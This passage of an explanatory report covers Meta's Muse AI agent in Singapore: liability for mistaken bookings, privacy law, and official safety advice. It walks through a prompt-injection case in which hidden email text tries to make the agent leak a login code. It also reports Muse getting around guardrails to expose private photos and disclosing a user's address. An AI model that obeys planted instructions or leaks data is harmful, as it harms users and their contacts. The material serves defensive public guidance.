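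The court held, by a majority, that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. It rejected the argument that the contracts were void for mistake. A contract may be void if one side knew that the other was seriously mistaken about its terms. Since a program can't know anything, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when he wrote the company's trading program. He hadn't expected anyone to trade at the fallback price by mistake.

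The case makes it difficult to get out of a purchase just because a program made it. Under Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act, a contract also isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed each step of an automated transaction.

It is less clear how the court's reasoning on mistake would apply to Muse. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so they always did the same thing in the same circumstances, and a particular person had chosen the fallback price. Nobody at Meta chooses which flight Muse books, and the user who benefits from the booking didn't program the agent. A court could look at what the user knew, what Meta knew or what Muse's record contained. Singapore's courts don't appear to have decided how to assess mistake for an agent built on a language model.

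### A $900 ticket for the wrong date

Suppose a Singapore user asks Muse to book a flight to Tokyo on 5 March. Muse finds a non-refundable S$900 ticket on a travel site that uses American date order, and enters 5/3, which means 3 May on that site. The user gets the spend request while stepping out of a lift, sees the right amount and approves it with a face scan. They notice the wrong month only when the confirmation email arrives.

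The details are invented, but losing a few hundred dollars is a realistic worry. The Information published a newsletter article titled *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*.

The travel site is the most likely source of any money back, so it makes sense for the user to contact it first. The user's legal claim against the site is weak, because the site received a valid order for 3 May and had no reason to know that anyone wanted March. The Electronic Transactions Act lets people withdraw some typing errors made on automated websites, but only if the site gave them no chance to correct the error. Most travel sites show a summary before payment. It is also untested whether an error by the user's agent would count. Even if the ticket is sold as non-refundable, the airline may allow a change of date for a fee, or return some of the taxes if the ticket is unused.

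Link would probably refuse to refund an unintended purchase by the agent. Even if Link treated this as an eligible payment problem, its US$500 limit wouldn't cover the whole fare of roughly US$700. The American refund guarantee wouldn't help either, because it excludes airline tickets, according to Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?*.

Link tells users that they can also dispute a payment through their bank or card company. This is usually done through a chargeback, in which the issuer reverses a payment under the card network's rules. These rules help most when a payment was fraudulent or the seller didn't deliver. Here the user approved the charge, and the airline is willing to fly them to Tokyo in May. The one-time card complicates a dispute because the user's bank paid Link, and Link paid the travel site. Link can argue that it did its job by making the payment.

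The user's strongest moral claim is against Meta, because Muse had the correct date but entered the wrong one. Muse's activity record should show both dates. The user would still have to overcome terms that make them responsible for the agent's actions. If Singapore law governs the contract, the Unfair Contract Terms Act may let a court reject an unreasonable exclusion of liability.

The outcome would then depend largely on what the approval request showed. If it displayed "3 May" in large type, Meta could argue that the user had a fair chance to catch the error. If it showed only the price, the user could answer that they had no way to check the date before paying. A paying subscriber may also have a clearer contract claim than someone who uses Muse for free. The Small Claims Tribunals can hear many consumer disputes of up to $20,000 without lawyers, but none of their published decisions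 appears to deal with an AI agent's mistake.

Unless the seller or Meta makes a concession, the user pays the $900 and has to buy another ticket for March. That seems harsh for one hurried tap, but the user had time to open the booking page and read the date. Link's FAQ gives people 10 minutes to answer a spend request in one part and 30 minutes in another, and either is enough for that check.

The user would have a much better chance of a refund if they had never approved the payment, or if the site had charged them twice. Link accepts refund requests for both, and a bank would have a clearer reason to investigate. Money lost through Muse's ordinary mistakes is harder to recover because the payment system works correctly and has the user's approval on record.

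For an expensive booking, the user can ask Muse to fill in the form and stop before payment. They can then check the date on the travel site and pay with their own card. This takes an extra minute or two, but it keeps any miles and travel insurance that come with the card.

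## What Muse learns about users and their contacts, and the law on it

Muse learns about its users as it does tasks for them, and about the people who write to them. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) gives users some control over what Meta does with this information, but gives much less to a friend or relative whose messages are in a user's inbox. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the Act, doesn't appear to have made a public statement on Muse.

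### What Muse collects and remembers

According to SiliconANGLE, Muse can connect to email, calendars, financial accounts, health and fitness apps, and smart-home devices. Sheasha also listed cars, and wrote that Muse can build its own connector to any other service that lets outside software connect. This means there is no fixed list of what it may collect. Someone who links a bank, a fitness app and a calendar puts in one place information that three companies used to hold separately.

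When Muse reads an email for a task, it may also save details for later. Meta advertises this memory as a benefit because Muse can act on something a user mentioned only once. Remembering guests' diets, for example, helps a user host a dinner party, but a dietary restriction can reveal a friend's religion or illness.

Information can also reach more people than a user expects. Reuters saw internal posts by Meta employees who had tested Muse. In one case, according to The Week, Muse got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos after it was asked to identify the toys at a child's birthday party. According to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), other posts showed that contractors had placed some of the phone calls users made through Muse, and that staff had raised privacy concerns about this. A user who asks Muse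 to ring a clinic could easily assume that only software will handle the details, but a contractor who makes the call needs at least the patient's name and the reason for the appointment.

### What Muse can work out

Muse can also infer personal details that users haven't stated. In September, Emma Roth linked her Gmail and Amazon accounts to Muse for a review in The Verge. Muse identified the state where she was visiting her family and told her that the information came from the shipping address on an Amazon order, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026). Roth wrote that Muse had gleaned an "unnerving amount of information" about her. Shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, according to AInauten's summary of the review, *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*.

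Anyone with access to both accounts could have made this simple inference. But most people would never give a friend that access, and a friend would have little reason to read through old orders.

Amazon now blocks Muse, but an order confirmation in a linked inbox may contain the same delivery address. That address could be more precise in Singapore, where a six-digit postcode usually identifies a single building and an online order also includes the flat number. If a user sends their mother a birthday present, the confirmation could give Muse her exact address, and the gift message could reveal that she is the user's mother.

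Roth also asked what Muse could learn from her social media accounts. It listed interests including anime, CrossFit and Labrador retrievers. Muse said it had read them through Instagram's API, which programs use to request data, and that Instagram doesn't show users that list. Roth checked the advertising topics in her Instagram settings and found only a few broader categories, such as fitness routines and consumer electronics. Her check doesn't confirm where Muse's list came from, and Muse's explanations of its own behaviour have been unreliable.

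Some of these inferences will be wrong. If a user sends several parcels to a colleague's flat, Muse might infer that the two live together. The PDPA still covers wrong inferences, since it defines personal data as data about an identifiable individual, "whether true or not".

### After a user disconnects an account

Suppose a user's sister emails to say that she is pregnant and has moved house. Muse reads the email while looking for a flight confirmation. A month later the user disconnects Gmail. This cancels Muse's access, so it can't fetch any new messages, but it doesn't necessarily remove what Muse has already read. Information from the sister's email could remain in:

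- Muse's memory, if it saved her new address or the due date
- the record of Muse's past work
- a file Muse made for the user, such as a contact list
- the servers that run the model or receive telemetry
- training data, if the user hasn't opted out

Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. He said that an agent given access to a credit card account, for example, can immediately access the whole transaction history and read it within seconds. Muse may not read all of it, since it can fetch just what an errand needs, but the user would have to check the activity record to find out.

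Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things. This should remove the due date from its memory, but Meta didn't explain in its launch post whether it also removes the email from the activity record or from data set aside for training. Meta's separate chatbot, Meta AI, has a similar command, but Meta warns that the chatbot may still refer to a deleted detail from recent chats. Similarly, Sataua reported that when people stop OpenAI's Dots from sharing memories with ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received, although people can request deletion.

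Training is the hardest use to reverse. Each example slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, so afterwards there is no separate entry about the sister for Meta to delete. It therefore makes sense to opt out before linking an account.

It is better still if Muse never receives the email. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains that users can set up a separate address for Muse and send it only the messages it needs. The user in this example would forward only the flight confirmation. They would have to find it themselves, which is part of the work they wanted Muse to do, but this is a small inconvenience for keeping years of other people's emails out of Meta's cloud.

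### Meta's terms on training and advertising

Meta uses people's interactions with Muse for training unless they opt out. David Singleton, the Meta executive who responded to the Toronto complaint, said the company would first remove "critical personally identifying information", according to The Week. His statement didn't define "critical". Removing names, phone numbers and addresses helps, but it doesn't always make a person anonymous. An email about a sister who teaches at a particular school and is expecting triplets would identify her to many people even without her name.

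A related problem is that Meta may train its AI on messages people choose to share with its AI features, a policy it clarified in a November 2025 update to *Privacy Matters* (2023). The recipient of a message may make that choice alone. The sister chose to tell one relative about her pregnancy, and had no say in whether that relative shared it with Meta.

Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations and VM data out of its ad systems is more reassuring. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) called the company's new emphasis on privacy a major shift for a business built on extensive use of customer data.

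It also contrasts sharply with Meta AI. Fortune (2025) described the company's October 2025 announcement about that chatbot as its first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of its core advertising business. The change took effect on 16 December 2025, and people could not opt out except in places with stricter privacy laws, such as the EU, Britain and South Korea, according to a blog post by the privacy software company Proton. Singapore wasn't among the exceptions it named. Someone in Singapore who asks Meta AI about prams may therefore see pram advertisements on Instagram, while asking Muse the same question shouldn't have that effect. Both assistants are available in WhatsApp, so people could easily confuse them.

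Meta's promise also seems not to cover purchases that shops report to it. Many online shops use Meta's advertising tools to report their sales to the company. If Muse buys a pram from one of these shops, the shop could report the purchase just as it would if the user had bought it themselves. That report would be neither a conversation with Muse nor data from the VM. Meta could cover such purchases by promising not to use anything bought through Muse for advertising, whoever reports it.

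Users also depend on Meta to keep the promise. Meta has a commercial reason to do so, because people are unlikely to link their bank accounts to an agent that supplies data to an advertising business. But its decision on Meta AI shows that it is willing to change how it uses conversations after people have come to rely on a product.

### The privacy notice in Singapore

The most relevant document for Singapore users is probably Meta's *Privacy Policy*, which has separate sections on retention, deletion and transfers between countries. Meta updated it on 23 July 2026, nearly seven weeks before the American launch, to add details about agentic AI and how the company personalises people's experience of AI, according to an unofficial copy, toolongdidntread's *Privacy Policy*. Earlier versions set no general time limit on retention. Meta decided case by case how long it needed to keep information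 to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests.

Meta also has a supplemental privacy policy for Singapore, in effect since 5 March 2026. It covers the company's virtual-reality products, including how headsets track people's hands and eyes, so it is little help in finding out how long Muse keeps users' email.

The matching terms of service for those products are an agreement between the user and Meta Platforms, Inc., the American parent company. Muse users in Singapore probably contract with the same company. This doesn't exempt Muse from the PDPA, because the Act's definition of an organisation includes companies that aren't formed or resident in Singapore.

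### What the PDPA requires of Meta

An organisation generally needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose their personal data, and must first tell them why it wants the data. It also can't require people to consent to more than is reasonable to provide the service.

A user who links Gmail to find a flight confirmation has plainly agreed that Muse may read email for that purpose. It is less clear that they have agreed to training if Meta mentions it only in a long policy. But Meta may not need their consent for training, because the Act has a "business improvement" exception that lets an organisation use personal data it already holds to improve its products. The exception applies only if the organisation couldn't reasonably do this with data that doesn't identify people, and if a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. In its March 2024 guidelines, the PDPC accepted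 that the exception can cover developing AI systems.

Those guidelines concern systems that make recommendations and decisions, such as a program that suggests products to shoppers. A shop's purchase records are very different from an inbox full of messages from clinics and relatives. Meta would find it harder to show that a reasonable person would consider the inbox appropriate training material, but the question appears untested.

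Users can withdraw their consent by giving reasonable notice. Meta must then stop collecting and using the data, unless the law allows it to continue without consent. According to the PDPC's general guidelines, withdrawal doesn't oblige an organisation to delete the data it already has.

**Retention.** The Act also requires an organisation to stop keeping personal data, or make it anonymous, once keeping it no longer serves the original purpose and there is no legal or business need for it. The Act sets no fixed time limit. After someone disconnects Gmail, Meta could reasonably argue for keeping the activity record for a while, because the user may need it to sort out a mistaken booking. Its argument for keeping the sister's due date five years later would be much weaker.

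Meta must protect personal data in its possession or under its control with "reasonable security arrangements". The standard depends partly on how sensitive the data is, so an agent that holds whole inboxes needs stronger protection than a restaurant's mailing list. Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple security, advised people not to install Muse because its access could let malware on their computer "invisibly hijack" their digital life, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

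The duty doesn't require perfect security, so it's unclear how it applies to prompt injection, which no developer has fully solved. Meta could argue that releasing Muse with several layers of defence was reasonable. A critic could answer that connecting millions of inboxes to software with a known weakness is unreasonable. The PDPC doesn't appear to have decided a case on this.

**Overseas transfer.** An organisation that sends personal data out of Singapore must make sure the data gets a standard of protection comparable to the PDPA's, for example through a contract that binds the recipient. Meta doesn't appear to have announced where it runs Singapore users' VMs. The rule applies most clearly when a local company sends customer records abroad. If a user gives their data directly to Meta, an American company, Meta might argue that the user made the transfer.

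**Breach notification.** Meta must notify the PDPC of a data breach that affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause someone significant harm. It has three calendar days to do so after concluding that the breach meets either test. If significant harm is likely, it generally has to tell the people affected too. A leak like the one through Muse's share links could quite easily affect 500 people.

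Agents make it harder to decide what counts as a breach. The Act's definition includes unauthorised access and disclosure, so it clearly covers an intruder copying emails from a VM. But when Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's address, it used a permission Robb had granted, so Meta could argue that the disclosure was authorised. The bank balances that appeared in an employee's conversation would be a stronger case of a breach if they belonged to a real customer whom Meta could identify. If Muse made them up, there was probably no breach.

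The PDPC can fine a large company up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore, or S$1 million if that is higher. People can also sue if a breach of the Act directly causes them loss or damage. In *Reed v Bellingham* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that emotional distress can count as loss or damage, but that losing control of one's data alone can't. A user whose private letters reached a stranger might therefore have a claim if the disclosure caused them real distress, but not if they were only annoyed.

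### People who never signed up

Even if a Muse user's sister has never used Muse, Meta may hold her address and news of her pregnancy. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) warns that 3.9 billion users of Meta's services could feed Muse's memory of their friends, family and contacts, who can't opt out. The figure greatly overstates how much Muse holds now, because most of those users haven't set up Muse. But the basic complaint is fair, because the sister can't turn off a connector in somebody else's account.

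She has little legal complaint against her relative, because the PDPA imposes no data protection duties on individuals acting in a personal or domestic capacity. This exemption is sensible, since few people would want to have to seek consent before saving a cousin's phone number. It doesn't cover someone who links a work inbox. A self-employed tutor who lets Muse read parents' emails is running a business, and has their own duties to protect the data and to have a lawful basis for sharing it with Meta.

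Meta doesn't get the personal exemption, because it is a company providing a service, but it may not need the sister's consent. The Act lets an organisation use personal data that one individual provides about another in order to get a service for their own personal or domestic purposes. For example, a florist can use a recipient's address to deliver flowers without asking the recipient's permission or notifying them.

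The exception probably also covers Muse when a user asks it to send the sister a present. It is harder to apply when Muse comes across her email while looking for a flight. The user gave Muse the message by linking the inbox, but did not intend to tell Meta about the pregnancy. Even if the exception covers the search, it covers only what Meta does to provide the service. Using the email to train a model serves Meta's purposes, so the company would need another basis, such as the business improvement exception. Without the sister's consent, that use would still have to be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

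Meta could also argue that it is only a "data intermediary", the Act's term for an organisation that processes data on another's behalf. Intermediaries, which often include cloud storage companies, must protect the data, limit how long they keep it and report breaches to their customer, but most other duties fall on the customer. If Meta had this role with private users, the customer would be the sister's relative, whom the Act exempts, so nobody would have to answer to her for how Muse used her information.

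This argument seems weak for Muse as a whole. Meta designed the memory, decides what Muse does unprompted and trains its models on the results, which is much more than storing files for a customer. But an organisation can be an intermediary for some activities and fully responsible for others, and no published decision appears to establish which of a personal agent's activities belong in each category.

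The sister can ask Meta what personal data it holds about her and how it has used that data over the past year, but she may not learn much. Meta might have to search other people's private machines to answer, and the Act restricts disclosures that would reveal personal data about someone else. If Meta introduces the Confidential VM, which only the user can unlock, the company may be unable to search at all, so stronger privacy for the user could make it harder for the sister to find out what data Muse holds about her.

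In practice, she depends mostly on her relative's choices. A user who sets up a separate address for Muse protects both of them.

### The British regulator's arrangement with Meta

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a more public approach. It spoke to Meta before Muse launched there on 24 November. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said the ICO had been clear that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public seems to include people like the sister, but Arnold didn't explain how someone without an account could exercise that control.

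Meta also committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, meant to let the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. This should help the regulator notice problems earlier than if it waited for complaints. For example, Meta's reports could show whether many users misunderstand a permission such as "Allow Always".

The scheme's value depends on details that the statement didn't give, including how often Meta must report, whether it must disclose every serious incident and whether the public will see any of the results. Arnold announced no specific change Meta had to make to Muse and no penalty for leaving the scheme. Because the scheme is voluntary, Meta could presumably withdraw without breaking the law.

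The scheme doesn't certify compliance either. TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reported that the ICO and the competition regulator had worked with Meta to ensure Muse complied with British privacy law. The ICO's own wording was more cautious and left Meta responsible for making sure its product complies.

Meta's binding duties come from British data protection law, which protects non-users better than the PDPA in some ways. The sister could ask Meta to erase her data or object to its use, although neither right is absolute. The PDPA has no general right to erasure. British law also normally requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Meta would probably rely on that exception, because writing to everyone who has ever emailed a Muse user would be impractical.

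Singapore's regulator could seek a similar arrangement without waiting for Parliament to change the law. The arrangement would be most useful if it required Meta to report how Muse handles information about non-users, because they are the least likely to know they have something to complain about.

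## The Singapore government's advice on personal AI agents

Three Singapore government agencies published *Using Personal AI Agents Safely and Securely* on 6 November 2026, less than two weeks after Muse's launch. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026), or CSA, issued it jointly with IMDA and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds the government's digital services. The document mainly advises people to give an agent only as much access as its tasks need and to make the important decisions themselves.

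The agencies name Muse, Dots, Grok Bot, OpenClaw and Hermes as examples. They also use Muse in an annex to illustrate the settings they recommend. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) noted their caveat that this does not endorse Muse or assess its privacy or security.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The first of the advisory's five steps is to connect only the accounts a task needs and, where possible, only part of an account, such as one folder. Lee reports in The Straits Times that the agencies suggest starting with something less sensitive, such as a secondary email account.

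A main inbox often holds years of payslips, clinic letters and family news, which an agent doesn't need for most tasks. A secondary account starts almost empty, so a mistake or a hidden instruction can expose only what the user has put there. The user can also see how the agent behaves before trusting it with more. This protection fails if the secondary address is the recovery address for other accounts, because the agent could then read their password-reset links.

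The agencies advise against connecting banking, government and healthcare accounts at all. Mistakes with these accounts are hard to undo, since money can leave a bank account in minutes and nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again. Government accounts in Singapore carry an extra risk because they share a login, the national digital identity Singpass. Singpass gives access to more than 2,700 public and private services, according to GovInsider's *Singapore strengthens digital ID's security with new passkeys authentication*. Anyone who could complete a person's Singpass logins could see their tax, pension and medical records.

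The government advises Singpass users to make passkeys their default login method, complete each login themselves and refuse any login request they weren't expecting. A Singpass passkey is a pair of matching keys, one on the user's device and one in the Singpass system. Many commercial passkeys can sync between devices through the cloud, but GovInsider explained that a Singpass passkey stays on a single device. Muse's machine in Meta's data centre therefore can't get a copy.

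The passkey protects only the login. If a user managed to log in to a government site inside Muse's browser and then handed control back, Muse would have access to the logged-in account. Visiting such sites in an ordinary browser is safer.

The agencies also tell people to check with their employer before connecting a work account. This is sensible because work emails may contain customers' data, which the employer is legally required to protect.

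### Login codes in a linked inbox

The agencies advise people never to give an agent their passwords, card details or one-time passwords, or any emails and documents that contain them. People can easily break this rule by accident, because linking an inbox gives the agent every one-time password that arrives there.

A second login check depends on keeping the code separate from the password. The website asks for the password, then sends a code to a place where only the account holder should be able to look. A thief who has bought the password from a leaked database can't log in without that code.

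Suppose an online shop emails its codes to an inbox the user has linked to Muse. A thief could try the following:

1. The thief emails the user a question about a second-hand bicycle, with hidden text telling any AI to put the latest login code in its reply.
2. The thief enters the stolen password on the shop's website.
3. The shop emails a six-digit code to the user.
4. Muse reads both emails and, if the hidden text fools it, drafts a reply containing the code.
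5. The user approves the reply without reading it closely, or has already chosen "always allow" for replies, and the thief logs in.

The code may expire within minutes, so the theft works only if Muse reads the inbox in time. Meta's defences may also catch the hidden text or stop the reply. No reported case involves Muse. But the separation between the password and the code is weaker even without a thief. If Muse can use the shop password in its secure storage and read the code in the inbox, it can pass both checks alone, and the code is no longer evidence that the user is present.

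The agencies recommend receiving authentication messages in a separate email account that the agent can't read. The user has to register the new address with each sensitive service and must not forward its mail to the inbox linked to the agent. Codes sent by text message are safer from an agent that reads only email, although an agent with notification access on an Android phone might see them. Recent versions of Android hide the codes they recognise from most apps with that access.

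### Keeping control of important actions

The second step is to start with read-only permissions and require approval before the agent does anything with significant consequences, such as sending messages, deleting or sharing files, or posting publicly. The agencies recommend one-time approval over "always allow".

"Always allow" requires users to judge every future message in advance, including ones they would never have imagined, whereas one-time approval only requires them to judge a particular message to a particular person. When Matt Robb chose "Allow Always", he couldn't have known that Muse would tell a buyer he was at home.

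One-time approval can produce so many requests that people stop reading them, as Meta's executives had already told Axios. Users can follow the agencies' advice and avoid this problem by giving the agent fewer jobs that involve sending or deleting things, so that requests are rare enough to read. Someone who wants Muse to answer 40 emails a day will probably either approve the replies carelessly or return to "always allow".

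The agencies also warn people not to rely only on chat instructions to limit an agent, because it may not follow them consistently. They advise using app settings, including those of the services the agent connects to. For example, if Google's access token allows only reading, Google will refuse a request to send an email even if every control inside Muse fails. Users can also cancel Muse's access from their Google account, without relying on Muse's app.

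Lee reported that the government also advises people to keep checking activity records, because agents may behave inconsistently even on similar tasks. If Muse books three restaurants correctly, that is some evidence that it will get the fourth booking right, but weaker evidence than three successful runs of an ordinary program would give about its next run.

### Data, hidden instructions and other people

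The third step is for users to find out what information the provider collects, who receives it, how long the provider keeps it and what happens after they disconnect an account. They should also check whether the data is used for training or personalised advertising. The agencies point out that many agents build profiles of both users and their contacts, and advise people to delete anything inaccurate or unnecessary from the agent's memory.

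This advice is good but hard to follow in full with Muse, because Meta didn't make clear in its launch post how much Muse deletes when a user tells it to forget something.

The fourth step concerns scams, especially instructions hidden in websites, emails, calendar invitations, documents or images. Users can't see these instructions if they are written in white on a white background. The agencies wrote that "the best protection is to limit what your agent can see or do". They also suggest watching the agent while it browses, downloading agents only from official sources and restricting who can give them instructions. This last precaution matters even for Muse, since anyone holding the user's unlocked phone could give it instructions.

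If an agent behaves strangely, the agencies advise users to stop it, disconnect the affected accounts, change passwords and look for changes they didn't make, particularly to email forwarding rules. A rule that copies incoming mail to a stranger would keep working after the agent was disconnected. The agencies also advise saving the activity records before deleting suspicious memories or add-ons, because the records may be the only evidence of what the agent sent and to whom. AsiaOne listed the official contacts: the ScamShield Helpline on 1799, the Singpass Helpdesk on 6335 3533, and the Cyber Aid form of SingCERT, CSA's incident response team.

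The fifth step asks users to think about other people. According to AsiaOne, it has three parts:

- Consider whether family, friends and colleagues would be comfortable with an agent reading or sharing their information, and delete details about them that the agent doesn't need.
- Tell recipients when an agent has prepared or sent a message.
- Don't instruct an agent to get around a website's restrictions, such as a paywall or a login requirement.

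The first part of the advice goes further than the law, since the PDPA places no such duty on people acting privately. The second part would have helped the buyer in Toronto. It also covers messages an agent has only prepared, such as a Muse draft that a person copies into an email and sends. Many people will find that excessive for a note to a hotel, but it matters much more when someone might rely on the message.

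The third part protects users as well as website owners. Getting past a login without permission can break a site's terms and, in serious cases, may be an offence under Singapore's Computer Misuse Act.

### Setting up Muse to plan a trip

A Singapore user who wants Muse to help plan four nights in Taipei with a friend, and who follows the advice closely, might set it up like this.

| Account or information | Setting | Convenience lost |
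|---|---|---|
| Secondary email account | Connected, read-only | Muse can't write to hotels, and the user has to forward confirmations |
| Personal Google Calendar | Connected, read-only | The user adds flights and hotel dates |
| Agoda | Connected, with approval for each booking | Muse can't take a cheap room while the user sleeps |
| Main inbox | Refused | Muse can't look up old bookings or preferences |
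| Work email and calendar | Refused unless the employer agrees | The user checks for clashes with meetings |
| Bank, Singpass and health accounts | Refused | The user checks card charges and vaccination records |
| Passwords, OTPs and card details | Refused | The user logs in and pays |

Muse reads the user's calendar and finds a free long weekend in March. It compares fares on public websites, which doesn't require an airline account, and looks for hotels through Agoda. The user's friend has a bad knee and needs a hotel with a lift, so the user asks her whether she minds Muse knowing this. Muse suggests two hotels. The user opens the booking page, checks the dates and the total, and pays.

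Stripe's Link hides the card number from Muse, so paying through it may be compatible with the agencies' warning about card details, but paying directly is more cautious.

The most serious loss is that Muse won't see changes to plans that arrive in the main inbox, such as a 2am email from an airline that has moved a flight. The user could give the airline the secondary address instead, but if the airline also sends login codes there, Muse can read them again. It is better to put the secondary address on the booking and use a different one for the airline's frequent-flyer account, if the airline allows it. Someone who follows all the email advice could end up with three addresses: a main one, one for the agent and one for login codes.

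After the trip, the user disconnects the accounts, cancels Muse's access in Google's settings and tells Muse to forget the friend's knee.

Muse is still quite useful without access to an inbox or a bank account. It can find dates, compare prices and give visa reminders like the one Koh received in her trial, which only required it to read her calendar. The user has to forward emails, fill in forms and make payments, which might take 20 minutes for a trip like this. That extra work seems worthwhile to keep Muse out of both accounts, at least for someone who travels twice a year. Someone who flies every week would lose much more time.

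A hidden instruction on a hotel's website could still mislead Muse under this set-up. But an attacker could steal little beyond some travel dates and confirmations, and Muse couldn't send an email or pay for anything without the user.

### Earlier guidance and what was new

Singapore had been issuing guidance on agents since the start of the year. On 22 January, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos. The framework was for organisations, and Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* listed its four steps: assess the risks and limit an agent's powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and promote responsibility among end users through transparency and training.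 The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the framework already included unauthorised payments and theft of personal data among the risks it described.

The warnings in May concerned OpenClaw, which users typically install and run themselves. People Matters reported that IMDA warned organisations and consumers against giving it unrestricted access to sensitive systems, files and applications. IMDA feared that a badly configured OpenClaw could "run amok", halting transactions and exposing confidential data.

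CSA followed on 28 May with an advisory for individuals and organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026). It recommended "least privilege" (giving software only the access it needs), human approval, regular updates and trusted "skills", which are add-ons that let OpenClaw do new tasks. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* also listed memory poisoning among the risks. In this attack, someone plants a false fact or an instruction in an agent's memory, where it can affect tasks weeks later.

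On 28 July, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) and IMDA issued a joint advisory for individuals on generative AI tools, such as chatbots and image generators. IMDA's *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals* recommends three practices: protecting one's information, verifying what the tools produce and keeping healthy boundaries with them. It advises people not to give an AI tool their full name, address or identity card number. It gives trip itineraries as an example of what people can delegate, unlike important life decisions.

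That advice suits a chatbot, which gets most of its information about users from what they type. It doesn't cover agents that can find an address in an old email, or mention hidden instructions, purchases or approval requests. Asking an AI to plan an itinerary also delegates much less to it than asking it to make the bookings.

Much of the November advice was familiar. The OpenClaw warnings had already covered limited access and human approval, and the questions about training data had appeared in July. The agencies' main contribution was to turn these principles into choices an ordinary person can make on a phone, such as which inbox to link and which approval button to press. The section on other people and the warning about liability also seem to be new in Singapore's consumer advice. The timing was good, because Muse had just brought agents to people who would never have installed OpenClaw.

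### Advice to users or duties on providers

The advisory has no legal force, so users won't be fined for linking a bank account and Meta doesn't have to change anything. The agencies warn that people remain responsible for what their agents do and may be liable, depending on the circumstances and the law. This describes existing law, but the advice could still count against a user in a dispute. A bank might argue that someone who gave an agent their card details after a clear warning was grossly negligent, though no reported case has tested this.

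Singapore has generally approached AI through guidance without penalties. Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026) noted that the January framework imposed no regulatory requirements. It contrasted the EU's tough rules with Singapore's reliance on existing laws, such as the one on personal data. Even CSA's June guidance for organisations that run agents isn't mandatory, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*.

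There are good reasons to start with advice. The agencies published theirs less than two weeks after the launch, and a new law would have taken far longer. Advice can also cover OpenClaw, where a duty on the provider would be difficult to enforce because anyone can download and modify the software. Guidance is also easier to revise than an Act of Parliament. IMDA calls its January framework a "living document" and had revised it by May. And some decisions belong to users, because Meta can't know which account would harm a person most if it leaked.

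Relying on advice means each user has to repeat work that the provider could do once. To keep OTPs away from the agent under the advisory, every Muse user has to open another email account and change their details with each sensitive service. Meta could instead filter out emails that look like login codes before they reach the model, and let users switch the filter off for a particular task. The filter would miss some codes, but it would protect people who have never heard of the advisory. Meta could also make one-time approval the default for messages to strangers and publish how long it keeps each kind of data.

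The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for building this sort of protection into the system. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) describes how a store of someone's personal data should work if AI systems are to use it. The user would control in detail who could see which parts and in what circumstances, and could quickly withdraw access and see who had used the data. The store would also have to be secure against attack. Schneier's proposed design gives the user the final say, but only if somebody builds the controls.

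British regulators have addressed providers more directly. In November the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators wrote jointly to ministers through their cooperation forum, DRCF (2026), setting out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market. They published the letter on the 16th, eight days before Muse reached Britain. These expectations are weaker than legal duties, but Meta changed its British terms after talks with one of the regulators and agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with another, so pressure on a provider can work without a new law.

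Singapore's July guidelines already encourage companies to give chatbot users one place to check what a chatbot can do, how safe it is and how it uses their data, according to CNA's *Singapore launches 'nutrition label' guidelines for GenAI chatbots* (2026). A similar label for Muse would give users much of the information that the November advisory tells them to research for themselves. However, Muse may not fit the guidelines' three categories of chatbot, since Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* pointed out that agentic assistants may not belong neatly in any of them.

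The government may require more of providers. In May, IMDA published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026). Three weeks before Muse arrived, Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). It isn't clear whether a consumer agent that books hotels would count as high-risk, but it probably should if it can also read its user's medical letters and spend their money. The case for a duty is strongest for protections that users can't provide for themselves, such as safe default settings and a clear limit on how long Meta keeps their data.

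## Why some people will not let an assistant act for them

Siew wrote at the launch that not everyone would let assistants like Muse run their lives. Surveys support this, although most people in Singapore seem to mind losing the final say more than getting an agent's help. In the most useful survey, by the payments company Global Payments, about a fifth of Singapore respondents would never leave a purchase to an AI agent, 65 per cent would want to approve every transaction, and 15 per cent would let the agent decide alone. Lianhe Zaobao reported these results nine days before Muse arrived, in *59%新加坡消费者接受AI代理购物 开放度高于英美但低于中国* (2026) ("59% of Singapore consumers accept AI agents for shopping, more than in Britain and America but fewer than in China").

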